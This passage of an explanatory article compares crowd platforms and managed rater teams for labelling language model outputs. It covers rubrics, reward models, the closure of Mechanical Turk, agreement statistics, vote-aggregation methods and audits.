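# Crowd platforms and managed rater teams for labelling language model outputs

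## What are crowd platforms and managed rater teams?

Crowd platforms and managed rater teams are two ways to get human judgements about the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers need many of these judgements because no program can check most of what a model writes. A letter of condolence, for example, has no single right answer as a sum does, and can only be judged better or worse than another letter. People paid to make these judgements are called raters, though the terms annotator, labeller and tutor also appear in papers and job adverts.

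A crowd platform is an online marketplace where many workers, whom the buyer doesn't know, do short tasks and are paid for each one. A managed rater team is a stable group that a developer, or a vendor working for it, selects, trains, supervises and audits. The choice between them affects how far a developer can trust its labels, what the labels cost, and who sees unreleased material. The options changed in 2026, when Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, which had been the best-known crowd platform for two decades.

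### Two tasks as a rater meets them

A preference label records which of two or more answers a rater judges better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) published more than 40,000 labelled comparisons collected for the chip maker NVIDIA, along with the instructions for raters. The rater sees a conversation with a chatbot and two candidate answers to its last message, each from a different model. The rater marks one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marks both as invalid, and then gives a reason in a sentence or two. Raters may search the web but may not get help from a language model.

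Much of the rubric (the written criteria that a rater must apply) deals with qualities that conflict. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity, while length and difficulty of language usually matter only as tie-breakers. In one worked example, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football championship. The first answer names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. The second gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first because it correctly answers the user's question.

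*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used a much barer preference task on Mechanical Turk. Workers earned one cent per comparison and saw a question, two answers and a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071), which stood for equal weight on helpfulness and on suitable length. Three workers judged each item, and the majority decided. Workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% on past work, but this doesn't show that they could interpret a vector, and one cent pays for little time to work out what it means.

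A safety label records whether a prompt or an answer is harmful or breaks a stated policy. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows the screen that raters used for a Google project. The left side displays a conversation of up to five turns between a chatbot and a person who was told to provoke it, with the last turn highlighted. The questions are on the right. The rater first reports whether the conversation is in English and comprehensible, then answers No, Yes or Unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy on polarising topics and endorsements.

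That produces many answers, but a developer usually wants one. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a study of 1,340 conversations of this kind, counts a conversation as unsafe for a rater if that rater answered "unsafe" to any question, and as unsure if there was no "unsafe" but at least one "unsure". This rule catches rare harms, but it also makes mistaken flags more likely. A rater who wrongly ticks "unsafe" on 1% of questions, independently each time, would flag about 15% of harmless conversations on a form with sixteen questions.

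Some later safety tasks require less detail from annotators, and others require more. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), annotators for the industry consortium MLCommons make a single yes-or-no decision about whether a response is unsafe, assuming a general-purpose assistant and a user in North America or Western Europe. Raters in the *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) survey work through 160 spoken dialogues, hearing and reading every turn before they choose a category of harm, a severity and the action the system should take. If the recording and transcript differ, unsafe content in either one counts.

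### What developers do with the labels

Preference labels mostly go into training a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on training models with human feedback, sets out the usual mathematics, which two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

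P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives 0.73 and a gap of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that raters chose are the likely winners. The developer then trains the language model itself to write answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert notes that most developers reduce each label to "chosen" and "rejected" at this stage, so the difference between "slightly better" and "much better" is lost.

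Developers usually use safety labels to train a safety classifier, a model that learns to predict the rater's verdict and can then screen users' prompts or the language model's answers. They also use both preference and safety labels to score a finished model, by counting how often raters prefer its answers to another model's or what share of its answers raters mark unsafe.

Random labelling errors matter less in training than in evaluation, because they partly cancel out over tens of thousands of training comparisons, whereas a few hundred labels may decide a close evaluation of two finished models. Systematic errors are a danger in both. If most raters favour confident prose whether or not it is accurate, more labels will only strengthen that preference in the reward model.

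### Who selects, trains and employs the rater

Several arrangements fall between the open crowd and the developer's own staff. The table shows the typical form of each, but individual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who selects the rater | Who trains | Who supervises | Who employs | Does the buyer know the rater? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open marketplace (Mechanical Turk, until September 2026) | Workers choose tasks; the buyer may set filters | Nobody, beyond the buyer's instructions | The buyer, by approving or rejecting work | Nobody; the worker is an independent contractor | By account number only |
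| Vetted panel (Prolific) | The platform verifies people; the buyer picks by background | The buyer, if anyone | The buyer | Usually nobody; the participant is freelance | Background, seldom name |
| Expert marketplace (Mercor, Handshake) | The firm checks credentials and proposes people | The firm or the buyer | The firm or the buyer | Usually nobody; the expert is a contractor | Credentials, sometimes name |
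| Vendor-run team (Scale AI, Surge AI) | The vendor, to the buyer's requirements | The vendor, on agreed guidelines | The vendor | The vendor, or nobody if the rater is freelance | Mostly through the vendor |
| In-house team (xAI's tutors) | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, as staff or on contract | Yes |

The open marketplace is the arrangement with the least management. Amazon Mechanical Turk advertised "a global, on-demand, 24x7 workforce" for jobs such as content moderation and data validation. According to its help pages, a visible timer started when a worker accepted a task, and the task went back to the pool if time ran out. Under the platform's *Participation Agreement*, Amazon supplied only the venue and disclaimed responsibility for screening workers or the people who posted tasks, and for the quality of the work.

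A vetted panel is a marketplace with information about who its workers are. Prolific has about 200,000 active participants in more than 40 countries, and buyers can filter them by credentials, experience and personality, according to *Human Data Vendors as Infrastructure*, a note by the investment researcher Sacra. Expert marketplaces offer workers with scarcer expertise. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, by the reporters Hornstein and Weinberg, describes firms that contract with lawyers, doctors and holders of doctorates to grade models' answers. Contrary Research, another investment researcher, presents such firms as two-sided marketplaces between knowledge workers and model developers. Their structure is close to Mechanical Turk's, except that workers need credentials to join.

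A vendor takes over most of the management. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task, which outsiders normally never see. In Lambert's account of a typical contract, they discard much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Some developers also recruit directly, and Wang and colleagues point to xAI's advertisements for tutors. Sacra describes in-house teams as suited to continuous, repetitive work, and laboratories that have one still use outside raters for a second assessment of a model's behaviour or when their own team lacks the right people.

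Real suppliers seldom fit one category. NVIDIA's preference data came from managed raters. Scale AI recruited and managed those for general, scientific and coding tasks, and the translation firm Translated did the same for other languages. Scientific tasks required a relevant degree, and coding tasks required work experience. Yet more than 6,400 people in 77 countries took part. With three to five labels on each of about 40,000 published comparisons, each person gave roughly 20 to 30 labels on average, so the workforce was very different from a small team that learns a rubric over months. The terms of work can also resemble a crowd platform's. Scale AI built its business on a large contractor base that it paid per task through a subsidiary platform, Remotasks, according to Sacra's *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure*.

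Crowd workers can also resemble a managed team. The workers who judged preference vectors for a cent had passed a filter on their track record. For the smaller DICES collection, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 Americans to fill quotas by age and ethnicity and had each of them rate all 350 conversations. They then discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing through the task or giving every conversation the same label. The researchers chose and audited these raters, so in that respect the group resembles a managed team more than an open crowd.

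The labels "crowd" and "managed" are of little use without details of how workers were selected, trained and supervised, and whether the same people stayed. Most published comparisons are between credentialed experts and crowd workers, so they test the effect of expertise rather than management. Neither *HelpSteer3-Preference* nor DICES compares a managed team with a crowd. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor quality of early preference data sets, from 2022 and 2023, partly to the use of crowd workers and volunteers with few quality controls, and partly to the weak models that wrote the answers. Later data sets improved in both respects, so comparing them with the early ones can't separate the two causes.

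The company that manages the raters can affect the labels. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer "better", while Translated's more often rated the two answers as nearly tied, although both teams used the same basic guidelines. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to state stronger preferences. They also suggest that Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier, and the answers closer in quality.

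### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005. It stopped taking new customers on July 30, 2026, but initially let existing customers continue, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. By late August, a notice on the site announced full closure. In Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk Is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, a former worker says people on the platform learned the news mostly from one another.

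Amazon Mechanical Turk "permanently closed on September 30, 2026," according to its *FAQs* (2026). Buyers have until October 30 to approve or reject finished work, after which approval is automatic. The closure also removes the Mechanical Turk workforce from two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, which companies had used to order labels and human review.

Amazon wrote only that it decided to shut down Mechanical Turk "following an assessment". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports no specific reason or official replacement for the platform, which was once said to have more than 500,000 workers. An organiser among the workers told CNBC that the service had been in decline while Amazon invested less and competitors gained ground. That is plausible, but Amazon has not confirmed it.

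The firms that now recruit raters for model developers include Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake, Turing and Prolific. Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality* puts annualised revenue in April 2026 at about $1.1 billion for Handshake, $1 billion for Mercor and $350 million for Prolific. These are an outsider's estimates, and Prolific's figure includes money passed on to raters. Demand for human judgement has evidently continued despite Mechanical Turk's closure. Research results from Mechanical Turk, including quite recent ones, now describe a labour pool that nobody can hire from any more. Separate evidence is needed to show whether they carry over to a vetted panel such as Prolific.

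### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if repeated labelling gives the same result, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Reliability and validity need different tests. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that people who collect labels routinely check reliability but take validity for granted. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people with experience of annotation projects. Their argument does not depend on the interviews, which are only limited evidence of how commercial vendors work because all ten people were researchers in North America.

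Raters can agree with one another because they all misread the concept in the same way, or because the instructions lead them all to the same mistake. A rule in NVIDIA's rubric might have this effect in a small way. Raters who find two answers equally good must lean slightly towards the shorter one. This will make raters more consistent, but their agreement can't show whether users also prefer the shorter answer.

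In the measurement scheme that Harvey and colleagues borrow from the social sciences, researchers first define the concept explicitly, then create an instrument such as a rubric and a form, then collect the labels, and finally check whether the results are reliable and valid. MLCommons' assumption that the user lives in North America or Western Europe belongs to the first step. It narrows the definition of "unsafe" before rating begins, so using better raters would not fix it.

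When labels look wrong, the remedy depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five:

- Error: the rater did not follow the instructions. The DICES raters who gave every conversation the same label are a clear case, and retraining, feedback or removal can help.
- Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the case, for instance when a rubric is silent about violence in fiction. Someone has to rewrite the rubric.
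- Impossibility: the item itself holds too little information, as with a garbled reply. Better raters make no difference, and the item should be repaired or dropped.
- Subjectivity: the answer depends on the rater's values or beliefs. More precise instructions can narrow the room for judgement.
- Identity: the label comes from the wrong kind of rater, such as an AI system in a task meant to record human preferences.

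A managed team has an advantage with the first two, since a supervisor can retrain raters and hear from them where the rubric is unclear, but it has no advantage with impossible items. On subjective questions, a small, uniformly trained team may even hide disagreement that exists among users. Harvey and colleagues also cite research by Zhang and others (2025) in which managers treated low agreement as rater error and refused to pay, although widespread disagreement more often points to unclear instructions or impossible items.

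A manager can test reliability directly by giving the same rater the same item some weeks later and seeing whether the answer changes. A 2025 survey by Abercrombie and others, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported doing so. The common shortcut for checking validity is to compare labels with an expert's, though an expert's judgement is also only a proxy for the truth. DICES, for example, includes a trust-and-safety specialist's safety ratings for its 350 conversations.

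### Agreement corrected for chance

Most studies instead report inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same item the same label. The raw percentage makes raters look more consistent than they are when one label is much more common than the other, as "safe" usually is. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 answers unsafe and agree on 90 of the 100. If each had assigned the ten "unsafe" labels at random, both would mark the same answer unsafe 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and safe 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82 of the 100 on average by chance.

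Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The modest 0.44 reflects a disagreement that the raw percentage doesn't show, since each rater flagged ten answers but only five were the same. If both raters had marked half the answers unsafe and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Two studies with the same raw percentage can therefore differ widely in how well their raters picked out the unsafe answers.

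Krippendorff's alpha makes the same correction and works with any number of raters, with graded scales, and with data where each rater labelled only some of the items.

Neither statistic has an agreed pass mark, and Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of this kind. The result also depends on which labels go into the calculation. Wang and colleagues report weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more heavily than small ones, of between 0.86 and 0.90 for their four groups of tasks. They calculated these after keeping only the three labels per item that agreed best and discarding items on which even those three were far apart. They acknowledge that this filtering contributed to the result. The figures describe the consistency of the data set that NVIDIA released, and the agreement among its raters before filtering must have been lower.

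## How does each arrangement check its labels?

Buyers on a crowd platform rarely speak to the workers, so most of their checks are automatic. They screen workers before they start, hide test questions in the work, and combine several workers' answers to each item. A managed rater team can use all of these methods, and its supervisors can also read a rater's work, explain a mistake, and check whether the rater repeats it.

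### Screening crowd workers

The cheapest filter is the approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that buyers accepted. Mechanical Turk recorded it for every worker, and buyers commonly set a minimum of 95%, 98% or 99%. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) tested whether it predicts good work. The study sorted American workers into fifteen groups of about fifteen people by approval rate and number of approved tasks, and gave them two tasks with known answers. In the harder task, workers had to mark every mention of two particular people or things in a document. In the groups with approval rates below 99%, fewer than a quarter of workers reached the score counted as a good effort. Workers below 99% also did worse on the easier task, rating sentiment.

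But when he reran the harder task with workers who had an approval rate of at least 99% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, 32 of 92 still fell short. An approval shows only that a buyer accepted the work, possibly without checking it. The filter also penalises newcomers, since one rejection in a worker's first fifty tasks means a rate of 98%. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports workers' complaints that 99% is unreasonably hard to reach because buyers often reject work without a clear reason.

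A qualification test measures performance on the task itself. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) used one to find people who could judge summaries of articles. All 200 of its Mechanical Turk workers had approval rates of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. The workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities, such as whether everything in the summary also appears in the article, and then explained the instructions in their own words. Next, they judged three summaries, answering yes or no for each quality, and the researchers compared these answers with their own.

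The last of the three articles came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Despite their near-perfect records, 62 of the 200 workers failed it. Only 26 passed the check and made at most one mistake in their ratings, and 12 of those completed another hour of rating.

These twelve seemed to agree with one another better than three researchers who did the same hour of work. The highest kappa for any pair was 0.55 among the workers and 0.27 among the researchers, although the comparison favours the workers because they formed 66 pairs and the researchers only three. However, Zhang and colleagues found that on a subset of the data, the labels from these heavily filtered workers matched expert judgements less well than expected, and concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness. An attention check can't identify people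 who read carefully but misunderstand the rubric.

### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer, usually an expert's, that the buyer mixes into the ordinary work. A worker who gets too many wrong may lose access to the task, and the buyer may have someone else relabel that worker's earlier items.

It takes a fair number of gold questions, whose answers the buyer already knows, to separate good workers from mediocre ones. Suppose each worker answers twenty and needs sixteen right to continue. A worker who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, but one who is right 70% of the time still has a 24% chance. Many crowd workers answer too few items for even this rough test. When Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected labels on Mechanical Turk for *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, a large number of workers on one task did the minimum of twenty items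 and left. A buyer who gave each of those workers twenty gold questions would have got no new labels from them.

The expert labels used as an answer key can also be wrong. In one task, workers had to say which kind of president a passage referred to. The expert had labelled Egypt's president as the head of a company, and nine of ten workers correctly disagreed.

### Several votes per item

Most buyers also collect several labels for each item and keep the most common one. This works well if workers make mistakes independently, meaning that one worker's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. If five workers are each right 70% of the time and choose between two labels, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

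0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.84

So five fairly unreliable workers produce a correct label 84% of the time.

Snow and colleagues measured how many crowd workers it takes to match an expert. Ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers checked how closely these ratings followed those of a panel of experts. On average, the combined ratings of four workers did as well as one expert's. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear.

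The result mattered in 2008 because it suggested that buyers could replace an expert's label with a few cheap ones. But it compares the average of several people with a single expert, and averaging several experts would also have improved on one. Headlines are also quick to read, while a rater comparing two long chatbot answers may have to check facts. Workers who skip that step are likely to miss the same errors, which averaging would not correct.

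Voting can't remove errors that workers share. Suppose that a fluent error, such as a plausible but false date, misleads every worker on 20% of items, and that workers are right 80% of the time on the rest. A single worker is then right on 64% of items (0.8 × 0.8). A majority vote of five workers raises accuracy on the other items to 94%, but still gets every misleading item wrong, so overall accuracy is 75%.

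| Votes per item | Independent errors, each worker 70% right | Shared error on 20% of items, workers 80% right on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 72% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 11 | 92% | 79% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

Under these assumptions, a buyer who kept only the items on which all five workers agree would reduce the accuracy of the data from 75% to 57%. All five agree on every misleading item but on only about a third of the ordinary ones, so misleading items would make up 43% of what remains.

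Real errors are rarely shared so completely, but the ceiling is a serious problem when workers judge language model outputs, which are often convincing even when they are wrong. Workers who secretly give the task to the same chatbot would also share its errors. Gold questions can reveal a shared error if some of them contain the kind of mistake that misleads people and the expert who wrote the answer key noticed it.

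### Weighting votes by accuracy

A simple majority counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. If the buyer knows each worker's accuracy, perhaps from gold questions, it can give each vote a weight:

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

If each vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the worker's odds of being right, a worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses between two labels gets zero. If one 90% worker calls an answer safe and five 60% workers call it unsafe, "safe" wins by 2.20 to 2.03. Snow and colleagues used a fuller version that also accounted for whether a worker leaned towards one label. Compared with simple voting, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged which of two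 events came first.

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that works without gold questions. For safety labels, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how often each worker says "unsafe" when the item is safe and when it is unsafe.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate how likely each item is to be unsafe.
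4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The second step distinguishes wrong "safe" labels from wrong "unsafe" labels. A worker who flags almost everything provides weak evidence with an "unsafe" label but strong evidence with a "safe" one.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, proposed a simpler model of careless workers. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that on each item a worker either gives the true label or answers from a habit unrelated to the item, such as always clicking the first option. It then estimates how often each worker makes a real attempt. The researchers tested it on the individual labels that Snow and colleagues had collected five years earlier. MACE improved on majority voting, raising accuracy from 90% to 93% on the sentence task and from 93% to 94% on the order of events.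 It made no difference on the question about presidents, where voting was already 99% accurate.

In its best version, MACE also produced reliability scores that had a correlation of about 0.9 with workers' true accuracy on all three tasks, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a worker's raw agreement with others. However, the model assumes that anyone who tries is right. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic but accept it to keep the model simple. If most workers try but believe the same false claim, MACE will treat their answer as the truth and lower the score of anyone who noticed the error. Dawid and Skene's method has a similar weakness because it also infers the truth from patterns of agreement.

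### Removing the weakest workers

Some buyers go further and delete the work of low-scoring workers. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to infer from a tweet and its picture how long the author would stay in the city: less than a day, up to a month, or longer. They required an approval rate above 95% and at least five seconds per task, but still had to discard about 30% of the labels because workers had failed basic checks or clicked at random.

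For each batch of labels, they then scored every worker with MACE, deleted all the labels of the lowest-scoring worker, and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. They repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68, and about 2.5 of the five labels they had ordered for each tweet remained.

The rise in alpha can't show that the labels improved. Hovy and colleagues had warned that dropping the workers who agree least always raises agreement, whatever the quality of their work. This process also has no natural stopping point before only one worker is left.

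A comparison with language models gives more reason to doubt the crowd's labels. Yu and colleagues also combined the answers of four models, and the filtered crowd's label matched the models' label for only 36% of tweets. Given how often each side used each label, labels assigned at random would have matched on about 46%, which makes kappa roughly −0.17. In the most common mismatch, the crowd's label was that the author would leave within a day, and the models' label was that the author would stay for more than a month. The researchers concluded that in 266 of these cases the crowd had judged the length of the visit to a particular place, such as a church, when the question was about the city.

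That looks like a shared misreading, and the filter would tend to preserve it. In a batch where most workers made this mistake, the filter would be more likely to remove anyone who read the question correctly, because their answers would differ from the others'.

However, the models are not an independent standard. Their labels agreed only moderately with one another, and where the researchers could settle a disagreement, they kept the models' label far more often than the crowd's. The crowd's poor score against the final labels (0.37, where 1 is perfect) therefore partly reflects how the researchers made those labels. The study does show that the filter left a more uniform group of workers. To test whether that group was also more accurate, the researchers would have needed to compare the removed and remaining workers on gold questions with independent answers. OpenAI reported that filtering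 its own data did not help, so filtering may not improve the labels.

### Checks inside a managed team

Managed teams start with some of the same tests. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects the practices that textbooks and dataset papers recommend. These include testing contractors as well as crowd workers before hiring them, and training experts too, because someone who knows the subject may not know the rubric. In a trial period, a new rater labels items that senior staff have already labelled, and a supervisor discusses the differences with the rater. The team then works in batches, and after each one the supervisor measures quality. If it is too low, the supervisor retrains raters, rewrites the rubric or sends the batch back. Once the results are steady, batches can be larger and checks less frequent.

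In double labelling, two raters judge the same item without seeing each other's answers, and a senior reviewer decides if they disagree. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the reviewer settles 90% of disputes correctly. The raters are both right on 64% of items, both wrong on 4%, and split on 32%. The reviewer correctly settles about 29 of those 32 points, which brings accuracy to 93%. A majority vote of five equally good crowd workers would reach 94%, but it would take five judgements per item, compared with an average of 2.3 for double labelling, though the reviewer's time costs more.

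Double labelling, like voting, misses errors that raters share. If a fluent error misleads both raters, they agree and the reviewer never sees the item. With a shared error on 20% of items, accuracy falls to 74%, almost the same as with five crowd votes. A managed team can only do better here if someone checks the items on which raters agreed.

A sampled audit is meant to do this. A reviewer inspects a random selection of finished labels and counts the errors. In the example, nearly a third of the agreed labels are wrong, so a reviewer who checked fifty of them would find about sixteen errors, if the reviewer isn't misled as well. The supervisor could then describe the problem in the rubric and retrain the whole team. A crowd buyer can run the same audit, but the workers who made the mistake may have left by the time it is finished.

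Small audits give imprecise estimates of the error rate. Klie and colleagues found that half of the published error rates came from samples of 200 items or fewer. If a reviewer finds 12 errors in 200 items, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

A larger sample won't help if the auditor misses the errors, as may have happened with TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations. Crowd workers had validated a quarter of its labels. The researchers who built it then inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but another group later checked every item and put the figure at 23.9%. A random sample of 300 would almost never miss the true rate by so much, so the first inspectors probably overlooked errors or the second group applied a stricter standard.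 Klie and colleagues, however, present the case as a lesson about sample size.

The clearest advantage of a stable team is its records of individual raters. If a rater labels 400 items a week and a supervisor audits 5% of them, the supervisor has 200 checked items after ten weeks. That is enough to notice that someone is accurate on coding questions but too lenient on medical advice. The same audit of a crowd worker who does twenty items and leaves would cover one item. The supervisor can also use the records to see whether feedback worked, and has a better reason to remove someone than a few disagreements with colleagues over labels.

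This close supervision also carries a risk. If one reviewer settles every dispute and gives all the feedback, raters will learn to predict the reviewer, and their agreement will rise whether or not the reviewer is right. A result from Snow and colleagues may show the harm one person's bias can do. On five of seven measures, a simple program trained on one crowd label per headline did better than a program trained on one expert's labels. They suggested that the biases of the several people who gave the crowd labels partly cancelled out, while a single expert's bias ran through the whole set. This was only a hypothesis, and the experts weren't a managed team, but it is a reason to rotate adjudicators and have someone from outside the team audit their decisions.

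### Which checks outsiders can verify

Papers that introduce datasets often leave out how the labels were checked. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about 300 of which involved human labelling or writing. Among those, 52% reported agreement between raters, 18% an error rate and 9% gold questions. Only 18% mentioned training raters and 8% giving them feedback. Where several labels had to be combined into one, 34% of papers used majority voting, and 46% didn't make their method clear. Only two used Dawid and Skene's method, although researchers had known about it for decades.

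These figures cover papers published up to 2022 and mix crowd workers, contractors and experts, so they don't compare managed teams with crowds. They also count only what researchers reported, and researchers may have done more. On the other hand, the sample favours popular datasets from leading conferences, so typical practice may be worse. One author rated all the papers alone, in several passes, so the survey has no measure of inter-rater agreement. In 2026, Harvey and colleagues still described labelling processes as poorly documented, though they relied partly on this survey.

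What an outsider can verify depends on what the developer publishes:

| Check | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Approval filter or qualification test | The threshold or test, and the number of people who failed |
| Gold questions | The questions, the answer key and each rater's score |
| Voting and weighting | Every individual label, with a code for each rater |
| Inter-rater agreement | The individual labels, including those the developer discarded |
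| Adjudication | The labels before and after the reviewer's decision |
| Sampled audit | The labelled items and the rubric |
| Trial period, feedback and removal | The team's internal records |

The crowd's checks are easier to verify because most of them leave data that a developer can publish without naming anyone. Hovy's group could test MACE on real workers because Snow's group had released every label, and outsiders could correct TACRED because they had its items. Gold questions are an exception, since publishing them makes them useless for future tests. A managed team's most distinctive checks rely on private conversations and personnel records. A developer can test its vendor by hiding its own gold questions in the work, but readers of its published evaluation usually have to trust the developer's description of how the team was run.

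## Does rubric training make labels better?

Clear rubrics and training usually make raters agree more. There is less evidence that they make labels more accurate, and much of that evidence comes from crowd workers, even though training is supposed to be a strength of managed teams. Gold questions and audits can catch a rater who ignores the rubric, but they can't clarify an ambiguous rubric.

### A borderline answer under two rules

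Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and the chatbot gives the maximum on the packet and the minimum gap between doses. Under the rubric, raters mark an answer unsafe if it could lead to harm. Two raters follow this rubric and disagree. One marks the answer safe because anyone can read the same thing on the packet, and the other marks it unsafe because it tells a desperate person which amount to exceed.

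A more precise rule might look like this:

- Dosing information from a medicine's public leaflet is safe.
- An answer is unsafe if it gives a higher dose than the leaflet or leaves out the maximum.
- Any dose is unsafe if the user has mentioned wanting to hurt themselves.

Both raters should now mark the answer safe. But if the user wrote "I can't go on like this" two messages earlier, the raters have to decide whether that counts as mentioning self-harm. The rubric writer could add this conversation as a worked example, or tell raters to send similar conversations to a senior reviewer.

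Authors can find many of these gaps before the main work starts. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on model training, recommends checking the draft against a checklist before any rater sees it. Raters then label a calibration batch of varied and difficult cases chosen by the author, because a random batch might contain many ordinary dosage questions and no ambiguous cry for help. If two raters can't settle a disagreement, a neutral expert decides, so the outcome doesn't depend on which rater is more stubborn.

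Trial periods for new raters often begin with training on the rubric. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments that leave a premise unstated, a lead expert went through the rubric with the raters before they labelled a practice batch. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), raters looked for contradictions between scientific peer reviews. Each rater labelled 25 pairs of reviews, then the researchers revised the rubric and gave targeted feedback. From the third round of training, most raters matched the experts on at least 70% of the contradictions. However, the rubric and the raters' experience changed together, so the result can't show which mattered more.

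A rubric author can find out which revision helped by making one change at a time. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with language models, which label the items again after each revision. This is harder with people because they may remember their earlier answers, so a human team would need new items of similar difficulty.

A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee agreement, even among experienced raters. Earlier research summarised in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that representative examples tended to raise agreement between people and model judges, while greater complexity lowered it. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) gives figures for experienced raters from a professional annotation company. On the task with the shortest rubric, about 3,900 characters, at least four of five raters chose the same label for 90% of items, compared with 45% on the task with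 the longest rubric, about 27,500 characters. The second task also had by far the longest items, so the rubric may not have caused the lower agreement.

### Applying a stated view or reporting one's own

Whether raters should agree depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, where raters apply one view set out in the rubric, from descriptive labelling, where they report their own. For the paracetamol answer, a prescriptive question would be whether it breaks the dosing rule. A descriptive question might be whether the rater would want a chatbot to give this answer to a relative, and a rater could honestly say no even if the answer doesn't break the rule.

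A developer needs prescriptive labels to train a classifier that enforces its safety policy, and descriptive labels to find out what people think of that policy. Röttger and colleagues complained that most datasets served neither purpose well, because their creators hadn't decided whether to encourage or discourage personal judgement.

They also ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk. They randomly divided 60 British workers into three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The tweets were difficult and had split earlier raters two to one. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with a link to detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but got only a one-sentence definition.

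| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The instruction to be objective had no effect without the detailed guidelines. The experiment compared rubrics within a single crowd, so it also shows that crowd workers can apply a detailed rubric consistently without a supervisor. But it measured only agreement, so it doesn't show whether the labels were valid.

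Training would have spoiled the descriptive group's labels. If a supervisor had corrected these workers until they agreed, the data would have recorded the supervisor's opinion 20 times. Raters in a descriptive task still need to understand the form, and a buyer should still remove anyone who clicks at random. The remaining disagreement may be what the buyer is paying for, especially if it is between social groups.

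### Experiments that keep the raters the same

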